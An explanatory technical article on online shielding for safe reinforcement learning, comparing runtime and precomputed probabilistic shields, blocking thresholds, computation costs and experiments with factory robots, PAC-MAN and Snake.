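# Online Shielding: Computing Safety Shields at Runtime for Stochastic Systems

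## What a shield does and how it is computed in advance

A shield stops a learning agent, such as the program steering a robot, from taking actions that a model of its surroundings shows to be too dangerous. Shields are usually built by analysing every situation in the model before the agent starts. Online shielding does this analysis while the agent is running, and only for the decisions it is about to face. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, a paper for the 2021 NASA Formal Methods symposium. A longer journal version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), adds a study of agents that train with such a shield. The method measures danger in the same way as earlier, precomputed shields and addresses a problem they have with large environments.

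### A robot that learns by trial and error

Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a service robot that drives through factory corridors to inspect faulty machines. Transporters carry parts through the same corridors, some of which are too narrow for two vehicles to pass. At every crossing the robot has to choose where to go next, and a bad choice can lead to a collision.

In reinforcement learning, the controlling program, or agent, learns to make these choices instead of having them programmed. It observes the current state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The robot might earn 20 points for an inspection, lose one point for every second and lose 500 for a crash. Over many practice runs, or episodes, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, to increase the total reward it can expect.

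The difficulty is that the agent starts without knowing what its actions do, so it has to explore by trying them. It often does this by taking a random action with some small probability ε and the best action known so far the rest of the time. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it a major limitation of reinforcement learning that an exploring agent will necessarily carry out unsafe actions. The robot learns that driving head-on into a transporter is bad by doing it. Penalties make crashes rarer as training goes on, but the agent receives them only after it has crashed. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in a review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that even after training, an agent that acts on its best knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

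To prevent a collision, a shield must predict it, which requires a model. The standard choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the factory, a state records every vehicle's position and whose turn it is to move. The model treats the robot's moves as free choices and the transporters' moves as random. For example, a transporter at a crossing might go straight on with probability 0.7 and turn with probability 0.3. Once a policy fixes the robot's choices, only the random moves remain, so every event has a definite probability.

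The designer also has to define what counts as bad. The usual tool is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. For a robot A and a transporter E on a grid, Könighofer and colleagues write "never collide" as

G ¬(x_A = x_E ∧ y_A = y_E),

where G means "at every moment". More elaborate rules, such as "a valve that opens stays open for three seconds", also qualify as safety properties, provided that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to prove a violation. The extra bookkeeping then goes into the states of the model, and the rule again comes down to a set of unsafe states that the system must not enter. A model checker is a program that takes the model and the property and calculates the probability of a violation from the model itself, without relying on sample runs. Rewards play no part in this calculation, so the shield can work on a much smaller model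 than the agent would need for planning its whole job.

### Blocking before or after the choice

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Suppose a transporter is coming down the left-hand corridor. A pre-shield would offer the robot only "straight on" and "right", while a post-shield would let it choose "left" but replace that with a safe action, such as "right".

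Whether pre-shielding or post-shielding is more convenient depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Several popular algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding simple. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one whose policy no longer changes, but it can interfere with learning because the agent chooses one action and receives the reward for another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) reduces this problem by having the agent rank several actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action.

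### The classical shield

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does not use probabilities. It treats the agent and its environment as two players in a game, in which the environment may make any move the model allows. An action is safe only if the agent can then avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

Könighofer and colleagues describe in their review an algorithm that works backwards from the unsafe states. It starts with D, the set of unsafe states, and adds every state where, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads into D. It repeats this step until D stops growing. The states left outside D form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. Every state in the winning region has at least one such action, so the agent never gets stuck. The running time is linear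 in the size of the model.

A transporter can trap the robot in a dead-end corridor of three cells that has a machine at the far end and a crossing at its mouth. Each vehicle moves at most one cell per turn, and the robot moves first. At the start, the unsafe states are those in which the robot and a transporter occupy the same cell. The first round adds the state with the robot in the last cell and the transporter in the middle one, because the transporter can drive into the robot if it waits, and the robot hits the transporter if it moves. The second round adds the states in which the transporter is in the first cell and the robot is deeper inside. The third adds those in which the transporter is at the crossing and the robot is anywhere in the dead end. Later rounds add states in which a transporter is still out on the factory floor but can reach the crossing no later than the robot can.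 The finished shield therefore blocks the robot from entering the dead end whenever a transporter is near enough to trap it, even if a collision is still many moves away.

The method's main appeal is that it looks ahead. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a water tank holds 100 litres, up to two litres flow in per second, and the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. They also tested robots in two small grid worlds, where computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the agents without a shield accumulated negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.

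The classical shield also interferes as little as an absolute guarantee permits, since it blocks an action only if the environment could use it to force a violation. It can still block many actions because it ignores probability, treating a transporter that turns into the dead end once a year the same as one that does so every hour. On a busy floor, the robot might never get to inspect the machine. If some transporter could always force a collision, the winning region is empty and no classical shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues show the effect of tolerating no risk with a simulated drone that delivers a package among buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5% per step. A shield that tolerated no risk over 20 steps made the drone take the longest route. With a tolerance of 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and collected more reward than under the zero-risk shield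 or with no shield.

### The probabilistic shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. An earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), describes the construction. The designers first model how the other vehicles behave. They watch each vehicle in small test layouts, count how often it takes each path depending on roughly where the robot is (near or far, north or south), and turn the counts into probabilities. Combining these probabilities with the real floor plan gives an MDP. A model checker then computes the risk of each action in each state.

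The calculation again works backwards from the unsafe states, this time with probabilities. Write r(s, h) for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and h = 0. Otherwise

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′,

and r(s, h) is the smallest of these risks over all actions a. Suppose that entering the dead end carries a risk of 2%, while waiting at the crossing, where vehicles arrive from three sides, carries 1.5%. The classical analysis rejects both actions. The probabilistic shield can compare them, and it blocks an action only when its risk exceeds a threshold, which Jansen and colleagues set relative to the safest action available.

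The calculation has a step limit h, or horizon, because unlikely events become nearly certain over unlimited time. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision per step has a risk of about 1% over ten steps, 63% over a thousand, and more than 99% over five thousand. With no limit, every action would lead to a violation with probability close to one, and the probabilities could no longer be used to tell a careful move from a reckless one. Jansen and colleagues also limit the horizon because the behaviour model is only an approximation, and its errors accumulate the further ahead the calculation goes. A short horizon also reduces the number of states the model checker has to examine.

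The shield's guarantee is weaker than it may look, because the risk of an action is computed as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which nothing forces it to do. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a four-step process in which one action fails with probability 10%, the other never fails, and the limit on the risk of failure over the whole run is 10%. At each step, the risky action appears to meet the limit because the agent could take the safe action at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with a probability of about 34%.

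A better design cannot simply remove this problem, because Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability, each corridor offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one corridor respects the limit. However, a shield decides based only on the corridor the robot is in. If it permits the fatal action in both corridors, it allows a policy that crashes every time. Forbidding the action in either corridor would interfere with a policy that respects the limit.

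Both kinds of shield also depend on the model and cannot prevent a hazard that it omits. The probabilistic kind needs the transition probabilities as well. Brorholt and colleagues relax this requirement by estimating the probabilities while the agent learns and updating the shield as the estimates improve, but they still assume the designer knows which transitions are possible.

### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

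Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and the ghosts correspond to the transporters. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for getting caught. The shield used a lookahead of ten steps. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
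|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but its effect on winning shrank as the number of ghosts grew. In the largest maze, the player survived long enough to collect many dots but never won. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon, since looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

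The second test, a warehouse in which fork-lift trucks fetch packages, is closer to industrial use. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was densest. Without a shield, the learning truck averaged −186 points and completed 16% of its runs. Shielding two crossings raised the average to −28 points and the completion rate to 31%, and shielding eight raised them to 420 points and 71%. Shielding more than eight changed little, which suggests that a few places account for most of the danger.

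Jansen and colleagues conclude that learning with a shield needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". The averages above support the narrower claim that an agent does much better during training when a shield protects it. They do not measure how the agent would behave without the shield after training.

### Too many states to analyse

A precomputed shield has to cover every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. On a factory floor with 100 positions, the robot and one transporter can be arranged in 10,000 ways. With four transporters, there are ten billion arrangements, not counting what each vehicle is doing.

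Jansen and colleagues limited this growth in three ways. They left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² for one PAC-MAN maze. They also analysed each ghost separately before combining the results, and ignored ghosts that could not reach the player within ten steps. The largest maze still took almost 270,000 runs of the model checker and about six hours of computing. Other researchers have simplified the model by grouping states together, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that this makes the risk estimates imprecise. The shield may then block harmless actions and keep the agent from finding its best policy.

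Most of the work of computing a shield in advance goes into situations that the robot will never meet. A robot that has just entered a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the far end, and the transporters can reach only a limited number of positions in that time. Könighofer and colleagues propose using the driving time to analyse only the situations the robot could face when it gets there.

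## Computing the shield before the next decision

Before the robot sets off, online shielding needs only a map of the factory and a description of how the other vehicles choose their routes. Then, each time the robot commits to a corridor, the shield builds a small model of what could happen until the robot reaches the far end and for a few turns after that. It computes the risk of each route the robot could take next and blocks those that are too dangerous.

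### The map and the other vehicles

Könighofer and colleagues call the map an arena. It is a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are single moves between them. A task is a chain of connected moves, such as driving the length of a corridor. The robot can choose a new task only at certain nodes, called decision locations. Every task must end at a decision location, and every decision location must have at least one task available, so the robot always has a next task.

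The paper's example is a grid of five by five tiles whose corridors form a square figure eight. The four corners and the two junctions at the ends of the middle corridor are decision locations. At the junction (1,3), a vehicle has three possible tasks. It can cross the middle corridor to the other junction, (5,3), which takes four moves, or drive to the corner (1,1) or (1,5), which takes two.

The other vehicles use the same map, but the model treats their choices as random. For each vehicle, a behaviour model assigns every decision location a probability distribution over the tasks available there. For example, a transporter at (1,3) might take the middle corridor with probability 0.6 and each of the other two routes with probability 0.2. The designer can estimate these probabilities by observing the vehicles, as with a precomputed shield, or set them from knowledge of the factory.

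In this basic form, a transporter's choice depends only on its own position, and not also on the robot's, as in the models of Jansen and colleagues. This form therefore cannot describe a driver who gives way to the robot. Könighofer and colleagues expect that including such behaviour would make the models harder to create but hardly affect the shield computation.

The vehicles take turns, starting with the robot. On its turn, a vehicle first picks a new task if it has finished its last one, then moves along one edge. A state of the MDP therefore records the vehicles' positions, whose turn it is, and the moves left in each vehicle's current task. In a decision state, the robot is next and has no moves left. The same decision location can belong to many decision states, because the transporters could be almost anywhere when the robot arrives. Recording a state after every move also ensures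 that a collision is detected when two vehicles meet head-on and try to swap places, because the first to move enters the other's tile.

These rules define an MDP for the whole factory. The shield generates the MDP's states from the rules only as needed, so it never builds the full MDP.

### The model of the next few turns

Suppose the robot has just chosen a task t, which takes |t| moves. Starting from each vehicle's position and current activity, the shield generates every state that can occur within |t| + h turns, where h is the horizon. The result is the sub-MDP.

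During the first |t| turns, the robot only drives, so all the uncertainty comes from the transporters. The robot is then at its next decision location, but the transporters may be in any of several arrangements. For the remaining h turns, the sub-MDP includes every choice the robot and the transporters could make.

On the figure-eight grid, suppose the robot leaves (1,3) for (5,3) just as a transporter at the corner (1,1) picks its next task, and that the transporter always picks each available task with equal probability. Half the time, the transporter takes the long corridor to (5,1) and arrives as the robot reaches (5,3). Otherwise, it drives to (1,3) and chooses again. Four turns after the start, it is back at (1,1), at (1,5), or halfway along the middle corridor behind the robot, each with an overall probability of 1/6. The robot can therefore face only four situations at its next decision.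 A precomputed shield would have to consider the transporter on almost all of the grid's 19 tiles, travelling in either direction.

The sub-MDP has no cycles, so one backward pass from the final turn is enough to compute all the risks. In the full MDP, the vehicles can drive around a block and return to an earlier state. The risk in that state then depends partly on itself, and a model checker typically has to refine its estimates repeatedly until they converge. In the sub-MDP, each state also includes the number of turns completed, so the same arrangement of vehicles on turn 3 and on turn 7 counts as two states. Within a turn, choosing a task gives an idle vehicle moves to make, and each move passes play to the next vehicle. The last vehicle's move adds one to the turn count, so no state can occur twice.

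The horizon has to be long enough to cover the task. In the journal version, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision locations. In their review of shielding, they mention much longer horizons for shields in general, such as the length of a mission or the expected battery life, but an online shield has to finish its analysis while the robot is driving.

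### The risk of each task

To compute the risk of a possible next task u, the shield fixes u as the robot's choice in every situation it could face on arrival. It then asks the model checker for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state. If nothing can go wrong before the robot arrives, this is

risk(u) = Σ q(s) · r(s, u), summed over all decision states s the robot could face on arrival,

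where q(s) is the probability of arriving in s, and r(s, u) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next h turns if the robot chooses u there. If a collision is possible on the way, the definition counts it in the risk of every task, because the calculation starts when the robot sets off.

The following table gives the result for the figure-eight grid with h = 4. The columns on the right are the three tasks available to the robot at (5,3).

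| Transporter's position on arrival | Probability | Back through the middle corridor | To corner (5,1) | To corner (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,5) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle corridor, heading for (5,3) | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted risk | | 22% | 25% | 0% |

Turning back causes a collision if the transporter is already in the middle corridor. It can also cause one if the transporter is at (1,1) or (1,5), because the transporter may then enter the corridor from the other end and meet the robot on the third turn. A horizon of two turns would miss those later collisions and give a risk of 17%.

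Könighofer and colleagues perform this calculation with Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example query for TempestPy, their current software for computing shields in advance. The query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` computes the minimum probability, over all policies, of reaching a state labelled "unsafe" within 15 steps. A query on a sub-MDP needs no step limit because the sub-MDP ends after |t| + h turns.

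The zero risk for corner (5,5) depends on what the robot does next. If the transporter was at (1,5) and is now coming along the bottom corridor, the robot has to drive back from the corner. In other cases, it has to continue. If the robot made the worst choice every time, the risk of this task would be 22%.

Like the precomputed shield, the online shield assumes that the robot will make the safest later decisions, because the robot's policy is unknown and may still be changing during training. Könighofer and colleagues note that assuming the most dangerous later decisions would give a stricter guarantee, since the shield would then block any task that some later behaviour could make too dangerous. Jansen and colleagues warn that such a shield may be too restrictive or leave the agent with no action.

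Another argument for the optimistic choice is that the relative rule described below never blocks the safest task, so the safe continuation the calculation relies on is still available when the robot gets there. Jansen and colleagues proved that their precomputed version of the shield does not change the lowest achievable risk. However, Heck and colleagues proved that for any relative threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which the shield allows a series of decisions that no policy within a given limit on total risk would make, and others in which it blocks a decision even though every policy consistent with the agent's choices so far stays within the limit.

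### Which tasks to block

Könighofer and colleagues take their blocking rule from Jansen and colleagues. The designer sets a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows a task u if

δ · risk(u) ≤ the lowest risk among the available tasks.

For a positive threshold δ, the shield allows a task only if it is at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. With δ = 0.1, the limit is ten times the lowest risk. Setting δ = 1 allows only the safest task, or several if they tie, and δ = 0 allows every task. A higher δ therefore makes the shield stricter.

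The rule always allows the safest task, because multiplying the lowest risk by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase it. This is why the threshold is relative. When every task is dangerous, a fixed limit of, say, 5% would forbid them all, even though the robot still has to do something.

The designer can also change δ while the robot is running, without recomputing any risks. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting it to 1 temporarily in especially critical situations. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ slightly to allow more actions, then restore the old value once the agent is moving again.

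A ratio doesn't reflect how large the risks are. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a task with a 50% risk of collision if the safest alternative has a 30% risk, but it blocks a task with a 0.3% risk if the safest has a 0.1% risk. A designer who cares about the probability of an accident may therefore prefer an absolute threshold λ, which allows a task only if its risk is at most λ.

The original conference paper mentions this alternative but warns that it may leave the robot with no permitted task. The journal version addresses this by having the shield fall back to the safest available task, as if δ were 1, when no task meets the limit. Pranger and Könighofer use the same combination in TempestPy, with a threshold of 5% in their example. With the fallback, λ no longer caps the risk the robot takes. If the available tasks carry risks of 40% and 45%, the shield lets the robot take the 40% task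 whatever the value of λ.

### When another vehicle makes its choice

The risks computed at the start of a corridor are averages over everything the transporters might do. By the time the robot arrives, the transporters have made some of those choices, so the averages can be badly out of date.

Suppose a transporter ahead will turn north with probability 0.8 or south with probability 0.2 before the robot reaches its next decision. The robot will then have three tasks, a, b and c. The shield uses δ = 0.1.

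| Task | Risk if the transporter turns north | Risk if it turns south | Weighted risk | Decision before the turn | Decision after it turns south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Block | Allow |
| b | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.12 | Allow | Block |
| c | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Allow | Allow |

The weighted risk of a is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. The lowest weighted risk is 0.02, so the cut-off is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.20, and the shield blocks only a. A stricter δ of 0.5 would lower the cut-off to 0.04 and allow only c.

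Now the transporter turns south. The lowest risk is still 0.02 and the cut-off is still 0.20, but task a now has a risk of only 0.05 and task b has a risk of 0.40. If the shield kept its earlier decision, it would allow b, with a 40% risk of collision, and block a, with a 5% risk. The average was correct when the robot set off, but it gave little weight to a turn south. An absolute threshold has the same weakness, since with λ = 0.15 the shield would also have allowed b and blocked a before the turn.

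Könighofer and colleagues therefore propose computing a new shield whenever another vehicle makes a choice, if enough time remains before the next decision. The new sub-MDP starts from the state the shield has just observed, so it leaves out the branches that can no longer happen. The update can take very little computation because the probabilities in the model have not changed, and the first calculation may already have produced the values for the branch in which the transporter turns south. In that case, the shield only has to change the starting state and reuse those values.

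Both papers present this step as an optimisation, but the example suggests that it also matters for safety. Their abstracts say that the shield analyses each state the robot could reach separately and uses the result when that state occurs. The formal definition instead gives each task a single averaged risk, and every possible situation on arrival gets the same list of allowed tasks unless the shield recomputes it for the robot's actual situation.

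A task's weighted risk never needs an update if it is zero. The weighted risk is an average of risks that can't be negative, so it is zero only if the task has zero risk in every situation that can occur. The task then stays safe up to the horizon whatever the transporters do, provided that the model is right and the robot makes the safest later decisions.

### When one task carries no risk

When one of the available tasks has zero risk, the relative rule allows another task only if δ times its risk is also zero. For any positive δ, the shield therefore blocks every task that carries risk. On the figure-eight grid, for example, the robot at (5,3) can only drive to the corner (5,5), even with δ = 0.001. Gradually lowering δ to help a robot that has stopped making progress has no effect in this case until δ reaches zero, and then the shield allows every task.

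This can easily happen. If the robot can wait in a protected bay that no transporter can reach, waiting has zero risk. The relative rule then forbids it to leave as long as every way out carries even a tiny risk within the horizon.

New information can have the same effect. Suppose task c in the example above had a risk of 0.02 after a turn to the north and zero after a turn to the south. Its weighted risk would be 0.016 and the cut-off would be 0.16, so the shield would at first allow b and c. If the transporter then turned south, the cut-off would drop to zero and the shield would allow only c, even though the risk of a is only 0.05.

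Heck and colleagues found this behaviour in tests of precomputed shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem. In all of them, some policy could avoid the unsafe states completely, so the relative rule, like a classical shield, allowed no risky choice for any δ they tried. In the smallest grid world, a corridor with slippery tiles and a pit, the classical shield accepted only 2% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. They also tried a version that allows a fixed margin above the lowest risk instead of a multiple of it. In many cases, that version either blocked as much as the classical shield or had no effect.

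An absolute threshold avoids the problem because it does not compare tasks. With λ = 0.05, the robot in the protected bay may leave by any route whose risk is at most 5%, even though waiting carries no risk.

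## Choosing between a runtime shield and a precomputed one

An online shield has to finish each analysis before the robot reaches the next crossing. Könighofer and colleagues measured how long an analysis takes in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and collects apples of its own colour. The crossings are the decision locations, and the shield has to stop its snake's head from hitting the other snake or its own body.

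### The cost of one decision

The experiments timed 200 shield computations per setting, for horizons from 10 to 29 turns and snake lengths of 10 and 15. Each timing includes building the sub-MDP and computing the risks.

| Horizon | Average time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 turns | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 turns | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 turns | Over 10 seconds | Minutes |

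The average grew more than tenfold between 20 turns and almost 30, or by at least a quarter for every extra turn. The reason is the number of states in the sub-MDP, which Könighofer and colleagues bound by

O(h · l^(n_a) · l^(n_e)).

Here h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and n_a and n_e are the numbers of decision states that the shielded snake and its opponent can reach within the horizon. The O means "up to a constant factor". The expression depends on l because a snake's body can bend at each crossing it passes, and the model has to record where it bends. With h = 15, l = 10 and three reachable decisions for each snake, the expression equals 15 million. A second opponent with three decisions would multiply it by a thousand.

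The bound grows exponentially with the number of decisions and does not depend on the size of the map. Analysis is therefore quick for long corridors and slow where there are many crossings or many vehicles close together.

The measured times grew more slowly with snake length than the bound did. With three decisions each, lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 would multiply the bound by eleven, but the measured times hardly changed. Könighofer and colleagues cite this to support their claim that the method scales to large environments, since longer snakes have exponentially more possible positions. However, the timings come from a single map with one opponent, so they do not show directly how long the computation would take on a larger map or with a second opponent.

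### The six-hour comparison

Könighofer and colleagues compare their online computation times with the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed to precompute a shield with a horizon of only ten steps for the largest PAC-MAN maze. The times come from different games, and the six hours covered every situation in the maze, while an online computation covers a single decision.

At one second per decision, six hours of computing would cover 21,600 online decisions. A robot that reaches a crossing every 20 seconds would take five days of continuous driving to make that many, and the shield would do its computations while the robot drove. In a simulator, these computations can slow training down, because a simulator can run much faster than a real robot and the agent may need a huge number of attempts. At one second each, 100,000 decisions would add about 28 hours to the training.

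Precomputing the PAC-MAN shield was slow because there were so many cases. Each run of the model checker took only about 0.08 seconds.

For horizons close to 30, Könighofer and colleagues estimate that precomputing a Snake shield would take days, because each of thousands of decision states would need more than ten seconds. At ten seconds each, 8,640 states would take one day. The estimate also assumes a separate calculation for every state, but a precomputed shield can calculate the risks in all states together, with one backward pass through the whole model for each step of the horizon. The time then grows only in proportion to the horizon. Fitting the whole model in memory is the harder constraint.

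### Conditions for computing at runtime

Könighofer and colleagues recommend online shielding when the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis time. They give no upper limit on how long a single analysis can take, so the robot may reach the next decision state before the shield has finished. It then needs a harmless action, such as waiting. If every state is a decision state, the method fails because there is almost no time to compute and the sub-MDP becomes enormous.

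These conditions suit a factory, where driving down a corridor or inspecting a machine can take minutes, but not a drone that has to correct its course many times a second.

Waiting can also make the analysis out of date, which the timings don't reflect. The sub-MDP describes where the transporters could be when the robot arrives. If the robot then stands at the crossing for three seconds, the transporters keep moving and the finished analysis no longer matches the situation. The designer therefore has to choose waiting places that the transporters cannot reach, or include the wait in the model.

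### Precomputed shields in 2026

TempestPy, a Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, has made precomputed shields much easier to use. It takes a model written in PRISM, a text language for describing MDPs, computes the risk of every action in every state once before training, and stores the results. The user then picks a threshold and attaches the shield to the training environment through Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. If the environment and the model represent states differently, the user also has to write a function that translates between them.

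TempestPy can also treat other vehicles as opponents that always make the most dangerous move, so the designer does not have to estimate how they behave. For a set of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, it generates the model automatically. Its main limit is the size of the model. It stores each state separately, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which describes large sets of states with compact formulas.

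Models with tens of thousands of states can still be small enough for a precomputed shield. Heck and colleagues took under a second to compute the lowest achievable risk in every state of their test models, the largest of which had 87,000 states. With that model, a shield using a relative threshold answered about 2,200 queries per second, including simulation time. A lookup at this size therefore takes less than half a millisecond, although Könighofer and colleagues warned in their conference paper that looking up actions in a huge database could cause significant delays. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports a precomputed shield for a version of Pac-Man with 100,000 states.

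For the 100-position factory floor, a precomputed shield is therefore simpler with one transporter, but four transporters have too many possible arrangements to store. Könighofer and colleagues say in their review that shielding can handle environments with billions of states, but they cite work by Jansen and colleagues, who had to analyse the ghosts one at a time.

### Switching to a backup policy

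Model predictive shielding also checks actions at runtime, but it relies on a backup policy that the designer supplies, such as braking to a halt. Before the robot takes the agent's next action, the system checks whether the backup policy could still keep the robot safe from the resulting state. If it could, that state is recoverable and the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

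*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle with limited brakes, which can stop in time only if it is far enough from the obstacle. By induction, a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state stays safe, because every recoverable state is safe and the backup policy leads from recoverable states only to other recoverable states.

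Random disturbances make this harder to ensure. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) use a backup controller that plans a path surrounded by a "tube", a region where the vehicle will stay with high probability despite the disturbances. They estimate the tubes from sampled runs. Their tests included balancing a pole on a moving cart and steering a particle that, like a car, cannot move sideways.

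Model predictive shielding handles continuous motion, and it only has to examine what the backup policy would do, whereas an online shield examines every available task. But it interferes more, because the backup policy replaces any action it rejects, while an online shield lets the agent choose any task that meets the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues also say that model predictive shielding can cause delays because it checks each state as the robot reaches it, whereas their shield does its analysis before the agent reaches the state.

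In the factory, the main difficulty is finding a backup policy that works. Braking protects the robot from a machine, but a robot that stops in a narrow corridor is still in the path of an oncoming transporter.

### How small risks add up

Computing a shield at runtime does not strengthen its guarantee. Like the usual precomputed shield, an online shield keeps no record of the risks the agent has already taken. With an absolute threshold of 10%, it would also allow the risky action at every step of the four-step process described earlier, giving a total risk of 34%. A robot that accepts a 5% risk at each of 20 crossings has a 64% chance of a collision.

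In their review, Könighofer and colleagues discuss two stricter rules. The shield could forbid the risky action, but in other models this can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. The shield could instead allow the risky action only if the agent has not taken it before. This keeps the total risk at 10%, but they note that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Such rules also restrict the agent because of past risks that caused no harm.

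Heck and colleagues propose an "optimistic" shield that keeps such a record in any MDP. Whenever the agent takes an action riskier than the safest one, the shield multiplies the extra risk by the probability of reaching that point and adds the result to a running total. In the four-step process, the first risky action adds 0.1, which uses up the allowance. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it.

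The running total covers only the path the agent took. In the earlier two-corridor example, taking the fatal action in the left corridor adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is within the 50% limit. The same is true in the right corridor, so the optimistic shield allows a policy that crashes every time. A "pessimistic" version assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the other corridor. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the tests it allowed the same actions as a classical shield.

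Keeping better records of the agent's past actions cannot avoid the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because those actions do not show what the agent would have done in the other corridor.

### A shield that grows between episodes

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that permits only some of the acceptable policies but ensures that every policy it permits respects the limit. It starts as a classical shield and goes through a record of an agent's proposed choices, each with the history that led to it. It adds a choice to its permitted list only if the most dangerous policy the longer list would allow still respects the limit. In the two-corridor example, the shield permits whichever fatal action comes first in the record and blocks the other.

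Heck and colleagues call one version of their shield an online shield, but Könighofer and colleagues use "online shielding" differently. The version by Heck and colleagues needs the lowest achievable risk of every state in advance, and the list of permitted choices changes at runtime. This shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the episode and may allow it from the next episode on.

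Updating the list mid-episode would be unsafe. Starting from the same list, a robot in either the left or the right corridor would immediately be allowed to take the fatal action. Together, the two permissions allow the policy that always crashes.

The table shows results for agents that ignore safety. Each pair of figures gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The fixed-margin shield is the variant of the relative rule mentioned earlier.

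| Test | Limit | No shield | Classical | Fixed margin | Growing between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 48% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Small drone world | 20% | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% |
| Large drone world | 20% | 91% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The fixed-margin shield broke the limit in two of the four tests, and in the corridor it was as strict as the classical one. But in the large drone world, it met the limit and allowed more choices than the growing shield did. The growing shield also depends on the agent repeating itself. When the agent acted at random in the small drone world, the growing shield allowed 72% of choices, the same as the classical shield, probably because a random agent seldom produces the same history twice.

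Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get around the impossibility result in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by requiring the agent to set limits on its future risk in advance. Each state has a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation still permitted from that state. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget.

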